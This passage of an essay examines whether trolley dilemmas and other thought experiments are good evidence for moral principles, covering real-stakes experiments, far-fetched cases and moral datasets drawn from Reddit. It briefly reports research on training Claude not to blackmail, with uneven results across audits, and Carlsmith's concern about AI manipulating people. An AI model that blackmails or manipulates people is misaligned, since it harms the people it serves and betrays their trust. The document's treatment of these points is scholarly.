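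The mouse experiment is less worrying for someone who tests principles against majority verdicts. Two thirds of the students who imagined the choice favoured redirecting the shock, and 84% of those who faced it redirected it. A principle that permits redirecting the shock fits the majority in both groups, even if a student's questionnaire answers don't predict what that student will do.

### Later experiments with real stakes

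Colman, Gold and Pulford ran real trolley problems before the mouse study. In one, participants' decisions affected which children would receive donated meals. Bostyn and Roets consider this a weaker test because, whatever the participants decided, the children ended up with more meals than they would have without the experiment.

Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Hypotheticals*, replaced the mice with people, who received real shocks. The later version of their paper, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, covers 794 participants in two studies. According to Bostyn's essay *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, participants answered hypothetical dilemmas and, two weeks later, met three people with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would get a painful but safe shock unless the participant walked up to the third and pressed a button on that person's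 shoulder. The paper says hypothetical answers "moderately predict" these choices, while Bostyn's essay calls the connection "only very modest".

After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn reports that people's first choice did not predict their second. This is possible even though two thirds repeated their choice, because many people will pick a popular option twice by chance. Some participants gave reasons that trolley problems rarely bring up. One thought the pair could bear the shock better because they had each other, while the third person sat alone.

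This makes the weak link with the hypothetical answers less surprising. Who has already suffered seems to be a legitimate moral consideration, and the standard trolley cases leave it out.

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, retested people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier. This time the trolley threatened other participants' $1 bonuses, and 301 people decided whether to divert it in each of 15 scenarios. People who had earlier let a trolley kill more people than necessary were more likely to let it destroy more bonuses than necessary, while those who had consistently minimized deaths were more likely to minimize lost bonuses.

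That is a long time for an answer to remain informative, but the results should be read with some caution. Only about 5% of participants ever let the trolley destroy more bonuses than necessary, so the first finding depends on very few people. Nearly nine in ten minimized losses in every scenario with bonuses on both tracks, which left little variation to predict. People who scored higher on a test of whether they question their first answer were less likely to minimize deaths consistently in the hypothetical dilemmas, but more likely to minimize losses when the money was real.

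The later studies suggest a weak link between hypothetical answers and conduct, but they provide little evidence about conduct when lives are at stake, since no ethics board would allow the experiment. *Switching Away from Utilitarianism* (Sheskin and Baumard, 2016) cites research in which people were less willing to sacrifice a few for the many when the harm was death than when it was injury or damage to property. People are probably more willing to redirect the loss of a dollar or a brief shock than a trolley that would kill someone.

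### Verdicts on other moral questions

The mouse study also provides some evidence about verdicts, because ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted what students thought they would do about imaginary mice. It is encouraging that answers carried over from one hypothetical sacrifice to another, but the cases were very similar.

Answers seem to carry over less well the more the situation changes. Most people approve of turning the trolley, yet Sheskin and Baumard describe findings that people prefer a car without an airbag to one whose airbag would save many lives but accidentally kill a few people. Most people are also unwilling to lower the cure rate for one group of patients to raise it for a larger group. According to Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, people who set aside the rule against harming in sacrificial dilemmas are no more likely than others to set aside moral rules elsewhere,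 such as the rule against lying.

The verdict about airbags may be a mistake. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks it comes from a rule of thumb against betrayal, which leads people astray when they apply it to safety devices. But if the verdict is right, a principle that permits harming a few people to save many fits the verdict in Switch but gives the wrong answer about airbags.

Someone testing a principle needs its record of matching people's verdicts on trolley cases to carry over to other cases. Being able to predict one verdict from another statistically would not help. Suppose that everyone who approved of turning the trolley rejected the airbag, and everyone who disapproved accepted it. Anna's verdict on Switch would then predict her verdict on airbags perfectly, but a principle that fitted the first would always conflict with the second.

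A programmer could test whether trolley cases predict moral judgment elsewhere by giving each one a realistic counterpart with the same numbers, means of harm and alternatives. The counterpart of Switch might be a decision to divert floodwater from a street with five occupied houses to a street with one. If the principle agreed with the verdicts about equally often in both settings, trolley cases would be a reasonable substitute for realistic ones. A language model could write thousands of such pairs, but people would have to check that nothing important had changed between the two cases. For example, the lone householder may have accepted the risk of flooding in exchange for a lower house price, whereas the workman on the side track made no such bargain.

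### Willingness to harm and concern for everyone

Utilitarianism counts everyone's welfare equally, but psychologists often call a person's judgment utilitarian just because they approve of pushing the man off the footbridge. Kahane thinks this label is misleading. Utilitarians reject every moral rule that stands in the way of the best outcome, but a person who approves of the push has set aside only one, and only in an emergency. Ordinary morality allows such exceptions, since most people also think one may lie to prevent a murder.

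People can approve of the push in Footbridge for very different reasons. One person might give most of her income to strangers and see the push as part of the same commitment. Another might think that five lives outweigh the rule against killing, but would never put a stranger's child before his own. A third might not much mind hurting people. We can't infer from their verdict that all three share an outlook.

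Some of the dilemmas make the confusion worse. An influential set from 2001 includes one about whether it is appropriate to murder an annoying architect. Researchers later counted "yes" as a utilitarian answer, although no utilitarian theory recommends it. In other dilemmas, the sacrifice also saves the life of the person who makes it, so a selfish participant has a reason to approve. In 2018, Kahane and colleagues proposed measuring how readily someone accepts harm as a means to a good end separately from how impartially they care about everyone's welfare.

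Callousness is only part of the explanation, however. In a 2018 study by Paul Conway, Greene and others, which Plunkett and Greene cite, approval of sacrifice also reflected concern for other people. And in the mouse experiment, students with more psychopathic traits approved more of sacrifice in the hypothetical dilemmas but were no more likely than the others to redirect the real shock.

Approval of Switch isn't especially utilitarian either. Sheskin and Baumard asked some participants whether it was morally acceptable to turn the trolley from five people towards one, and 70% said it was. They asked others whether it was morally required, and only 36% said it was. People do recognize some requirements, since 92% of participants in a second study thought turning the trolley was required when the side track was empty. In a third study, with one person on each track, only 28% thought turning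 the trolley was acceptable. A simple utilitarian would say that turning it is required in the first case and acceptable in the last.

These figures show that the result of a test depends heavily on what the programmer asks. Utilitarianism implies that the bystander is required to throw the switch. The majority verdict agrees with the theory if the prompt asks whether throwing it is permissible, but contradicts the theory if the prompt asks whether throwing it is required. Sacrificial dilemmas also leave out much of what the theory demands. Utilitarianism might fit every verdict in a set of 100,000 trolley cases and still conflict with what most people think about spending money on their own children when strangers need it more.

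### The defence of dilemmas as probes

Plunkett and Greene reply that critics have misunderstood the purpose of trolley dilemmas. Researchers use them to separate processes within a single mind, and are interested in the contrast between Switch and Footbridge. According to Greene's dual-process theory, people weigh harms and benefits in both cases, which favours acting, but the push in Footbridge also provokes an emotional reaction strong enough to make most people reject it. If this is right, people with weaker emotional reactions should approve of the push more often. Studies have found this in psychopaths and in patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in emotion.

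On this view, expecting the dilemmas to sort people by their morals is like using the Müller-Lyer illusion as an eye test. In that illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. Psychologists can learn little from it about how well any one person sees, but they have learned a good deal about how vision works. Conway defends the dilemmas in a similar way in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, where Kahane responds that the dilemmas we care about extend far beyond trolley cases.

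Bostyn and Roets answer that comparing an imagined choice with a real one can also reveal how the mind works. In their own comparison, fewer people refused to press the button when the mice were real, whereas the dual-process theory seems to predict more refusals, because real mice would provoke more emotion. Greene could reply that five real mice awaiting a shock are upsetting too, so emotion may have favoured pressing the button.

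The defence seems sound about what psychologists can learn, but it helps someone testing principles only indirectly. The Müller-Lyer illusion teaches us when to distrust our eyes, but nobody would use it as data for a theory of how long things are. If Footbridge is a similar illusion, the verdict on it should not count against a principle, and the psychology belongs among the background theories that help people decide which verdicts to withdraw.

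The analogy also assumes a kind of measurement that ethics lacks. We can measure the two lines to confirm that they are equal, but no measurement shows that pushing the man and throwing the switch are morally equal. Königs, in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, distinguishes an optimistic solution to the trolley problem, on which people's verdicts respond to a morally relevant difference between the cases, from a pessimistic one, on which they don't. Greene's theory is compatible with either, because an emotional reaction to the push might be a distortion or might be how people notice that something is wrong. It is a further question whether such unrealistic cases can be evidence about right and wrong at all.

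Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) offer a defence that is more useful for case-testing. They argue that few people will ever have to choose between one life and five, but everyone judges those who do. A participant who says that the bystander may throw the switch is judging what someone else may do. A moral principle is supposed to give the right answer to that question, so her judgment matters much more here than her own behaviour beside a cage of mice.

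### Answers and conduct in language models

Researchers seem to have published little on whether a model's answers to sacrificial dilemmas predict its conduct in other tasks. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues asked models how much money they would give up to spare someone electric shocks. When asked once what they would do, ten of the 11 models kept nothing. When they decided trial by trial, those ten kept average amounts ranging from nothing to £13.23. Because the ten had all given the same single answer, it could not be used to predict which of them would keep the most.

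But no real person was in pain in either format, so the study compares two kinds of hypothetical answer. Anthropic's attempts to train Claude not to blackmail people are closer to a test of conduct. Training that improved Claude's results on the blackmail test did not always improve its results on the separate audits.

A more direct experiment would give the same sacrificial dilemmas to a few dozen models, then have each one work as an agent on a task with a similar trade-off. For example, a model managing a simulated hospital's deliveries might be able to prevent five patients from missing a dose only by diverting a sixth patient's supply. The instructions would not mention ethics. No one would get hurt, so researchers could set the stakes as high as they liked, which they can't do with human participants. But a model might infer that the hospital was probably not real, just as many of the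 students suspected that the mice were safe.

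## How much weight far-fetched cases deserve

People's verdicts on trolley cases could be correct even if they are useless for predicting what people think about vaccines. If pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong, a principle that permits it is mistaken about at least that case, however odd the case is. It is unclear whether people can tell right from wrong in such cases and, if they can, what follows for other cases. A language model can write a thousand dilemmas about telepaths as quickly as a thousand about unpaid rent, so anyone who uses AI to test principles has to decide how much weight to give the far-fetched ones.

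### Kinds of far-fetched case

Some far-fetched cases are merely rare. Trolleys do run away, but hardly anyone has stood at a switch as one approached five people. Others need technology that nobody has, such as the machines for rescuing distant children that Frances Kamm imagines when she asks what we owe to people far away. Others are physically impossible, such as Thomson's case in which seeds drift through the air, take root in carpets and grow into people. Even a case about ordinary events can be unrealistic, because its description leaves out nearly everything and makes the outcomes certain. Surgeons do lie to patients, but no real surgeon could know, as an invented one can, that the lie will never do harm.

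Most of the famous cases are unrealistic in more than one way, and something impossible in a case can later become possible. The Transplant case described an impossible operation until surgeons learned to transplant organs in the second half of the twentieth century. The case is now unrealistic mainly because the surgeon is certain that all five patients will live.

An answer on AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers reply to readers' questions, also distinguishes unlikely events in our world from worlds where the whole context of life is different, such as one with very few people. It defends Kamm's machines on the grounds that we can imagine adding them to our world without changing anything else. People-seeds are harder to add, since a world with them would presumably have different families and laws.

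### Why philosophers use them

Kamm recommends changing one feature of a case at a time, as a scientist would in a laboratory. Real events rarely allow this. Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, cites Thomson's reply to Foot as an impeccable example of comparing cases.

Foot had asked why a tram driver may steer towards one person instead of five, while a judge may not frame an innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill several people. She answered that we may kill one person rather than kill five, but may not kill one to save five. Thomson tested this answer by changing the facts. She replaced the driver with a bystander, who will have killed nobody if he does nothing, and in 1985 she still thought he could turn the trolley. Then she made the surgeon in Transplant responsible for his five patients' failing organs. If he doesn't kill the healthy young man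 for his organs, he will have killed five people, yet he still may not operate. Foot's answer gives the wrong result in both cases. In one version of the second case, the surgeon had tried to murder the five and then repented. That situation is unlikely to arise in a real hospital together with a healthy visitor of the right blood type, so someone had to invent it.

The other argument for using far-fetched cases is that many principles are meant to hold everywhere. For example, if only consequences matter, that must also be true in a world of people-seeds. A defender can limit the principle to the actual world, which is reasonable if its purpose is to guide decisions. But a principle that holds only because of certain facts about our world seems to depend on a deeper principle that explains why those facts matter. Critics can then test the deeper principle on worlds where the facts are different.

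### Whether to trust the verdict

The philosopher James Wilson distinguishes objections to a thought experiment's external validity from objections to its internal validity, which is how far we can trust the verdict on the imagined case itself. Dowding makes much the same distinction.

R. M. Hare's objection concerns internal validity. He argued that moral intuitions are habits people acquire for ordinary life. A strong aversion to killing innocent people is an excellent habit, because killing one person hardly ever saves five, and people are bad at recognizing the exceptions. The aversion persists even when a philosopher stipulates that a case is one of those exceptions. Hare, a utilitarian, used this argument to dismiss cases like Transplant.

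But people judge unfamiliar situations all the time. A child who has learned that stealing is wrong can easily blame a dragon for stealing a village's gold. The dragon is far-fetched, but the verdict depends only on the theft. Hare's objection is strong when the verdict should depend on the unfamiliar part of a case, as in Transplant, where it depends entirely on the surgeon's certainty.

Jonathan Dancy and Jakob Elster complain that fantastic cases leave out too much. Dowding illustrates this with the people-seeds story, which leaves open whether the things that grow in the carpet are people or only like people, and whether they talk to their neighbours. Readers who fill in these details differently may reach different verdicts, and nobody can tell which unstated assumption made the difference. Ordinary cases leave out just as much, but readers fill the gaps with the same common knowledge.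 The best reply is to state the missing details in the strange cases and see whether the verdict changes. A language model could write 50 fuller versions of the people-seeds story in a few minutes.

Readers may also refuse to believe the details of a story. Jonathan Haidt asked people about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Nearly everyone said it was wrong. When Haidt asked why, they mentioned birth defects or psychological harm, though the story rules out both. Dowding thinks a philosopher who takes the story at face value might find nothing wrong with what the siblings do. In real life, though, contraception sometimes fails and secrets come out, so he thinks the case has no external validity, even for real siblings in the same situation.

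Allen Wood and Barbara Fried object for other reasons to cases whose outcomes are certain. Wood says that trolley cases withhold facts that a decent person would want before acting, and that bystanders should not operate a railway's switches. Fried points out that most of the conduct we need principles for, such as driving or building, imposes small risks on people whom nobody can identify in advance. A principle drawn from cases of certain death may not cover those risks, or it may forbid all driving.

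One reply is to start with cases where the harm is certain and then lower its probability. A programmer could ask people whether it is permissible to expose one person to a 50% risk of death to save five, then a 1% risk, then one in a million. The answers would show where people's verdicts change, and so how far a principle about certain harm extends to risky conduct. This would not add the other facts that Wood wants the cases to include.

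### Whether the verdict carries over

Even a correct verdict on an imagined case may not hold in other cases. In 1975, James Rachels used a matched pair of cases to argue that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Smith seems no worse than Jones. Rachels concluded that if most killings are worse than most cases of letting someone die, some other difference must explain it.

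Shelly Kagan called the mistake in such arguments the additive fallacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he thinks they assume that each feature of an act contributes separately to its moral status, which is the sum of those contributions. If so, a feature that makes no difference in the bathroom case makes none in any other. Kagan asks why the contributions should be added rather than, for example, multiplied.

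Suppose the wrongness of an act is the strength of the victim's claim not to die, multiplied by 2 if the agent kills the victim and by 1 if the agent lets the victim die. If an attacker can't be stopped any other way, the attacker has lost that claim, so its strength is zero.

| Victim | Strength of claim | Killing | Letting die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent person | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |

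Someone who compared killing with letting die only in cases of self-defence would find no moral difference, and another 10,000 such pairs would give the same result. But killing is sometimes worse than letting die. In Rachels's pair, both men want a child dead, and that may be so bad that it hides any moral difference between killing the child and letting the child die.

Other pairs suggest that killing is worse than letting die. Foot imagined someone driving to save five people from drowning. He may drive past one person who needs help, but it seems he may not drive over someone trapped on the road. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill gives matched pairs in which killing seems worse, and says that either our intuition about his pairs or our intuition about Rachels's must be mistaken. If Kagan is right, both intuitions could be correct, because the difference between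 killing and letting die might matter on the road but not in the bathroom.

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, is less sure that additivity matters. One reason for doubt is that whether values add up may depend only on how we define the features. In the table, for example, we could replace "killing" with the narrower feature "killing someone who isn't an attacker", which always adds 5, and the numbers would add up again. Brown's own argument is that additivity is significant for material objects, whose parts can exist independently, but not for propositions. Redefining the features doesn't rescue Rachels's method, however, because no case of self-defence contains the narrower feature, so comparing such cases can't show whether it matters.

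The better answer to Kagan is to vary the background as well as the feature being tested. A machine could compare killing with letting die in a thousand situations, from euthanasia to war, and report where the difference mattered. This would improve on a single pair of bathtub cases, though it might produce only a long list of situations without establishing how much weight killing has in general.

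Dancy, in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* (1985), argues that it is hopeless to extract a principle from an imaginary case and apply it to a real one. Even if the real case shares everything that explained the verdict on the imaginary one, some further difference may change the verdict. But the same could happen between two real cases. If Dancy is right, the problem is with general principles, and restricting a case set to real events would not solve it.

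Singer's drowning child case is not far-fetched. But someone who found a child drowning in the pond every day might do better to persuade the neighbours to build a fence. Dowding uses this variation to show that the case may support working for global reform more than it supports giving aid directly.

Scientists also reason from unrealistic cases. The law of the lever assumes a rigid beam and no friction, but an engineer can add the friction back and calculate how far a real lever will depart from the law. Dowding notes that this is seldom possible with moral stories. For example, nobody can calculate how much the verdict on Transplant should change if the surgeon is unsure that the new organs will work.

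He makes an exception for stories whose structure we can write down exactly. In one by David Estlund, a patient needs one doctor to cut him open and another to sew him up. He lives if both act, but if only one does, he ends up worse off than if neither had. Each doctor therefore has good reason to act only if the other will, and the same reasoning applies to any two people whose outcomes rank in that order. Who is to blame when neither acts still depends on the details.

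### The violinist and the surgeon

Thomson's best-known case outside the trolley literature involves a violinist. You wake up in hospital connected to an unconscious violinist who has a fatal kidney disease. Only you have the right blood type, so the Society of Music Lovers has kidnapped you and connected his circulation to your kidneys. He needs you for only nine months, but he will die if you unplug yourself before then. Thomson thinks it would be good of you to stay connected, but she doesn't think you have to.

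Thomson was criticizing an argument against abortion which holds that a fetus is a person, that every person has a right to life, and that this right outweighs a woman's right to decide what happens to her body. She accepts for the sake of argument that a fetus is a person. The violinist is certainly a person, so if you may unplug yourself from him, a right to life isn't enough to show that unplugging him or having an abortion is wrong.

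This case has fairly good internal validity. The story is bizarre, but the verdict depends on things readers understand, such as kidnapping, illness and months in bed. How much external validity it needs depends on what Thomson wanted to prove. Dowding says she wanted only to block the inference from a fetus's right to life to the wrongness of abortion. One correct verdict can do that, even if no such kidnapping ever happens. Harman (2015), in *Is It Reasonable to Rely on Intuition in Ethics*, attributes to her the broader conclusion that an ordinary abortion is permissible even if an early fetus has the same moral standing as anyone else. To support that conclusion, the verdict must carry over from a kidnapping to a pregnancy that follows consensual sex.

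Thomson also imagines "people-seeds" that drift in through windows and grow into people. You have put mesh over your windows to keep them out, but one of the screens is defective and a seed takes root. This case resembles pregnancy after failed contraception more closely than her violinist case does, but it is also much stranger, which makes our verdict about it less trustworthy.

The violinist case also has a real counterpart. In 1978, a judge in Pennsylvania refused to order a man to donate bone marrow to his dying cousin, though he called the man's refusal morally indefensible. Thomson had similarly argued that if the violinist needed your kidneys for only an hour, refusing him would be indecent, but he would have no right to them.

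Transplant changes more when we make it realistic. Suppose each of the five operations has a 90% chance of success, so the surgeon can expect to save 4.5 lives by taking one. A simple utilitarian would still tell him to operate. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that someone finds out, in which case 100 people will die because they are afraid to see a doctor. That adds ten expected deaths, so the operation does far more harm than good. With these numbers, utilitarianism permits the operation only if the chance of discovery is below 3.5%, and a surgeon planning a murder is likely to judge that chance poorly.

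A utilitarian can therefore say that the conflict comes from the unrealistic parts of the story. The critic's best reply is that the theory now reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. It forbids the operation because it would frighten patients, but surely the young man has a complaint of his own. Transplant is thus better evidence about what makes killing wrong than about what a utilitarian surgeon would do. Dowding thinks the case could refute utilitarianism by itself only if moral truths were like mathematical theorems. If moral theories are more like scientific ones, the case gives a strong reason to doubt utilitarianism but does not refute it.

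Collecting only verdicts can also miss the point of a case. In Bernard Williams's example, a captain will kill twenty local people unless a visitor, Jim, kills one of them. Under utilitarianism, Jim should kill the one. If most people agreed, a test that collected only verdicts would support the theory. But Williams used the case against utilitarianism, because the theory implies that Jim's choice is obvious and that he has nothing to regret.

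### Strange cases that will become real

Some cases that are far-fetched for people will be routine for AI systems. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith says part of philosophy is deciding how concepts apply in unfamiliar situations, and he expects AI systems to do a lot of this. His main example is manipulation. People have rough ideas about when a parent or an advertiser goes too far, but a highly capable AI would be much better than either at predicting and controlling how someone responds.

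Suppose such an AI knows that a woman will agree to a treatment if it explains the options one way and refuse if it explains them another way. It could ask her which explanation would be fair, but her answer might also depend on how it asked. In other cases, Carlsmith says, there may be no time to ask, or the situation may be too complicated for any human to understand.

Excluding this case as science fiction would leave a principle about manipulation untested where people will rely on it most. Yet verdicts on it are shaky because nobody has lived with such a being. Carlsmith also suspects that there is no objectively correct way to extend some moral concepts to new cases, although people may care a lot about which way an AI adopts. If so, a verdict on a new case may partly be a decision about what the principle should cover, and asking more people would reveal their preferences but not a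 correct answer.

Carlsmith adds that strange cases sometimes matter less. For example, it is unclear whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but the features that make this unclear may also make the pattern less valuable than ordinary living things. He thinks the stakes are higher with manipulation, since systematic manipulation of humans by AIs would be an existential catastrophe.

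### Full weight, no weight or a discount

A tester could give verdicts on far-fetched cases the same weight as other verdicts, ignore them, or give them less weight the further the case is from familiar experience. The choice depends largely on how often such verdicts are correct.

Suppose two principles disagree about a case, exactly one is right about it, and we initially think they are equally likely to be true. If 98% of verdicts on familiar cases are correct, a single conflicting verdict lowers a principle's probability from 50% to 2%. If only 60% of verdicts on far-fetched cases are correct, a conflict lowers it to 40%. If only half are correct, people are doing no better than guessing, and a conflict shouldn't change the probability at all. Far-fetched cases therefore deserve full weight only if people judge them as well as familiar ones, and no weight only if people are guessing.

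Neither assumption is plausible for all far-fetched cases. People's judgments about the violinist are more than guesses, though their judgments about people-seeds may be little better than that. *A Moderate Defence of the Use of Thought Experiments in Applied Ethics* also defends some uses of thought experiments, while granting that heavy reliance on them is odd in a subject so concerned with practical life.

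A discount is the best of the three rules, though someone has to set its size. Nobody can look up the share of verdicts on far-fetched cases that are correct, but a programmer can find an upper limit. Suppose a programmer collects verdicts on ten fuller versions of a far-fetched case, which fill in the background without changing anything that ought to matter. If the act is judged wrong in six versions and permissible in four, at least four verdicts are mistaken, so no more than 60% are correct. At 60%, it takes ten independent verdicts on far-fetched cases to match one on a familiar case. A machine can write ten cases in seconds, but if Hare is right, their verdicts may not be independent, because the same habit could distort all ten.

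A verdict on a far-fetched case deserves less weight the further the things it depends on are from people's experience. The thieving dragon needs almost no discount. Robert Nozick's utility monster gets so much more pleasure from everything than anyone else does that utilitarianism would give it everything. Our verdict on that case needs a large discount, because we would have to grasp a pleasure far greater than any we have known to judge it properly. Carlsmith's cases about manipulation probably need a large discount too, but they will still arise. A principle that conflicts with an unreliable verdict on one of them has not passed the test, and the programmer should treat the question as open.

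DeGrazia and Millum say that when judging a counterexample, it helps to consider whether similar ones are likely to arise in familiar cases. Their example is the principle that people act involuntarily whenever something external causes them to act. Anyone who accepts a tutoring job for reasonable pay is a counterexample, and there are countless others like it, so the principle must be rejected. The bone marrow case is similarly a more familiar counterpart to the violinist case. When a machine produces a counterexample about telepaths, the programmer could ask it for the most ordinary case that raises the same conflict, and ask people about that case first.

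## Everyday moral life in the datasets

People judge familiar cases more reliably than far-fetched ones, so a good case set would include many familiar cases. But every way of collecting them misses something. To see what is missing, we need some idea of what ordinary moral life contains.

### Moral events in an ordinary day

For *Morality in everyday life* (2014), Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues recruited 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada and signalled each person's phone at five random times a day, between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., for three days. Each time, participants reported whether they had done something moral or immoral in the past hour, been the target of such an act, witnessed one or heard about one, and described any such act in their own words.

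Of 13,240 replies, 28.9% reported a moral or immoral event. At that rate, about three and a half of the 12 hours covered each day would contain one. The researchers sorted the events by the moral concern involved:

| Concern | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Care or harm | 50.6% |
| Fairness | 13.9% |
| Honesty | 12.8% |
| Authority | 5.6% |
| Sanctity | 5.2% |
| Loyalty | 4.8% |
| Self-discipline | 3.8% |
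| Liberty | 3.3% |

Slightly more than half the events were good acts, which collections of dilemmas mostly leave out. People were more than twice as likely to hear about a bad act as a good one, so a set of cases drawn from what people tell each other would contain too many bad acts.

People may overestimate how often morality comes up in conversation. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, participants guessed that 21.5% of their interactions touched on it, but researchers who coded recordings of daily conversation found moral content in only 4.7% of samples. This doesn't contradict the phone study, which asked about events, because someone can help a neighbour with her shopping without either of them mentioning morality. But the low figure suggests that conversation transcripts would be a poor source of moral cases.

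### Disputes that people post online

The largest known collection of everyday dilemmas is a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?". Users describe something they did, or are thinking of doing, and commenters say who is at fault. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) sorted the forum's posts into 47 topics. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) looked instead at what the poster might have done wrong. People labelled about 5,000 posts using a list of 29 types of dilemma, and a program trained on those labels classified all 369,161 posts. A post could belong to several types. The table lists five types, with the average share of comments that blamed the poster.

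| Type of dilemma | Share of posts | Comments blaming the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Doing something that a partner, relative or friend objects to | 44.2% | 32.7% |
| Not doing something that such a person wants or expects | 24.0% | 23.6% |
| Causing harm or offence by accident | 22.9% | 34.7% |
| Having a feeling that may be wrong, without showing it | 12.7% | 28.1% |
| Passing judgment on someone | 8.7% | 42.7% |

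Overreacting to someone's behaviour (35.7% of posts) and rudeness (21.2%) were also common. Posts about cheating had the highest share of comments blaming the poster, at 45.3%. More than 80% of the posts mentioned an identifiable relationship, such as mother, boyfriend or manager, whereas the people on Thomson's trolley tracks are strangers to the bystander.

These verdicts can count against a principle, such as the principle that we must do whatever our close relatives reasonably expect of us. The posts about failing to meet such expectations probably include many counterexamples, because commenters blamed the poster less often for this than for anything else on the list.

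Reddit's users are young (44% are under 30), so Yudkin and colleagues also asked a representative sample of 510 Americans to describe a time when they worried that they were in the wrong. The frequencies of the 29 types in the two groups had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match. Accidental harm was the most common type in the representative sample.

The forum is therefore a fair guide to the situations in which Americans doubt their own conduct, but it is an easier test of principles than its size suggests. On average, 31% of the comments on a post blamed the poster, so a principle under which nobody is ever at fault would match the other 69%. Anyone using these posts should compare a principle's score with 69%, or balance the set so that posters are at fault in half the cases.

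### The main datasets

Researchers who test language models have relied heavily on this forum. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) collected 30,000 post titles from it, 32,000 situations from a forum for confessions, and others from an advice column and a collection of short stories. It ignored the forum's verdicts and paid workers to write rules of thumb for each situation. ETHICS (2020) contains more than 130,000 scenarios in five areas, including justice and common-sense morality. Its longer common-sense cases come from the forum, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). Scruples (2021) consists of forum posts with the community's judgments, of which there are 625,000 according to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026). For Moral Stories (2021), paid workers took rules from *Social Chemistry 101* and wrote a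 short story about following or breaking each one.

In *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) used GPT-4 to turn situations from *Social Chemistry 101* into dilemmas. One situation was eating a food you don't like. GPT-4 added that you are a guest, that your friend has put a lot of effort into the meal and that refusing might offend. The resulting dilemma is whether you should force yourself to eat it.

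Two newer datasets return to text that people wrote themselves. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) introduced the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which contains every dilemma posted to the forum in the second half of 2024. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), Wingate, Carty and colleagues searched 837,989 ChatGPT conversations for ethical and personal questions to see whether models mention religion when they answer.

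| Set | Cases | Where the cases came from | Who gave the verdicts | What it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Social Chemistry 101* | 104,000 | Forum titles, confessions, an advice column, short stories | Paid workers | Which rules of thumb apply? |
| ETHICS | Over 130,000 | Paid workers; the forum, for longer cases | Paid workers and forum users | Several things, such as whether an act is wrong |
| Scruples | 32,000 | The forum | Forum users | Who is in the wrong? |
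| Moral Stories | 12,000 | Paid workers, using rules from *Social Chemistry 101* | The same workers | Which act follows the rule? |
| DailyDilemmas | 1,360 | GPT-4, using situations from *Social Chemistry 101* | Nobody | Which of two acts would you choose? |
| Moral Dilemma Dataset | 22,451 | The forum | Forum users | Did the poster act acceptably? |
| AllFaith (Wingate and colleagues) | 150 | ChatGPT users, faith groups and the researchers | Nobody | An open question; the score depends on mentioning religion |

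The first six sets all draw at least partly on the same forum, directly or through *Social Chemistry 101*. Pooling them would produce about 300,000 cases, but the six sets are not independent samples of moral life. A kind of wrong that people rarely post about will probably be scarce in all six.

The older sets are still in use. In 2026, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* tested models on ETHICS and on Norm Bank, a compilation that includes *Social Chemistry 101*, Moral Stories and part of ETHICS. *Where Paths Split* (2026) used DailyDilemmas along with posts from the forum, and Shaw and colleagues tested their irrelevant stories on Norm Bank and 250 forum posts. Current models have probably seen the older sets in training and may remember the verdicts. The Moral Dilemma Dataset avoided this at first by using posts written after the tested GPT model's training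 data ended, but that doesn't work for newer models trained on later data. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used 2,939 posts from early 2025.

Two of the sets have no verdicts, which suits their purposes. Chiu and colleagues wanted dilemmas without definite right answers so they could see which values a model prefers. To test principles on these dilemmas, someone would have to obtain a verdict on each one, and many might remain undecided. The Moral Dilemma Dataset is more useful here because it records how much commenters agreed about each post, from an even split to unanimity. A programmer could use the nearly unanimous posts as counterexamples and treat the evenly split ones as open questions.

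### What each source leaves out

People post on the forum only if they are unsure whether they were at fault and think the story is worth telling. This excludes acts that are clearly fine or clearly terrible. Yudkin and colleagues accept that the worst harms are probably missing, so they don't take the harsh verdicts on cheating as evidence that people generally consider dishonesty worse than harm. The poster also tells only one side of the story. If a man writes that his sister "exploded over nothing", commenters have only his account of what upset her.

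Shortening a post removes more detail. *Social Chemistry 101* kept only the titles, such as "not wanting to hangout with sick girlfriend". The verdict surely depends on whether she has a cold or cancer, and whether the poster visited her yesterday. Each scenario in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) has one short sentence of context. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* instead dropped posts under 1,000 characters, which keeps more of the background but loses disputes that people can describe briefly.

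Even a long post usually describes one episode. Suppose a woman is slightly unkind to her husband once a day for 30 years. That makes nearly 11,000 small wrongs, and readers of a vignette about any one of them would probably think it hardly mattered. Taken together, they may be among the worst things she ever does. A principle that judges acts one at a time could fit the verdict on every vignette without covering how she treated him over the whole marriage. A set of separate cases also can't represent how one act affects the next, even within a day. Hofmann and colleagues found that people who had done something good were more likely than average to do something bad later that day.

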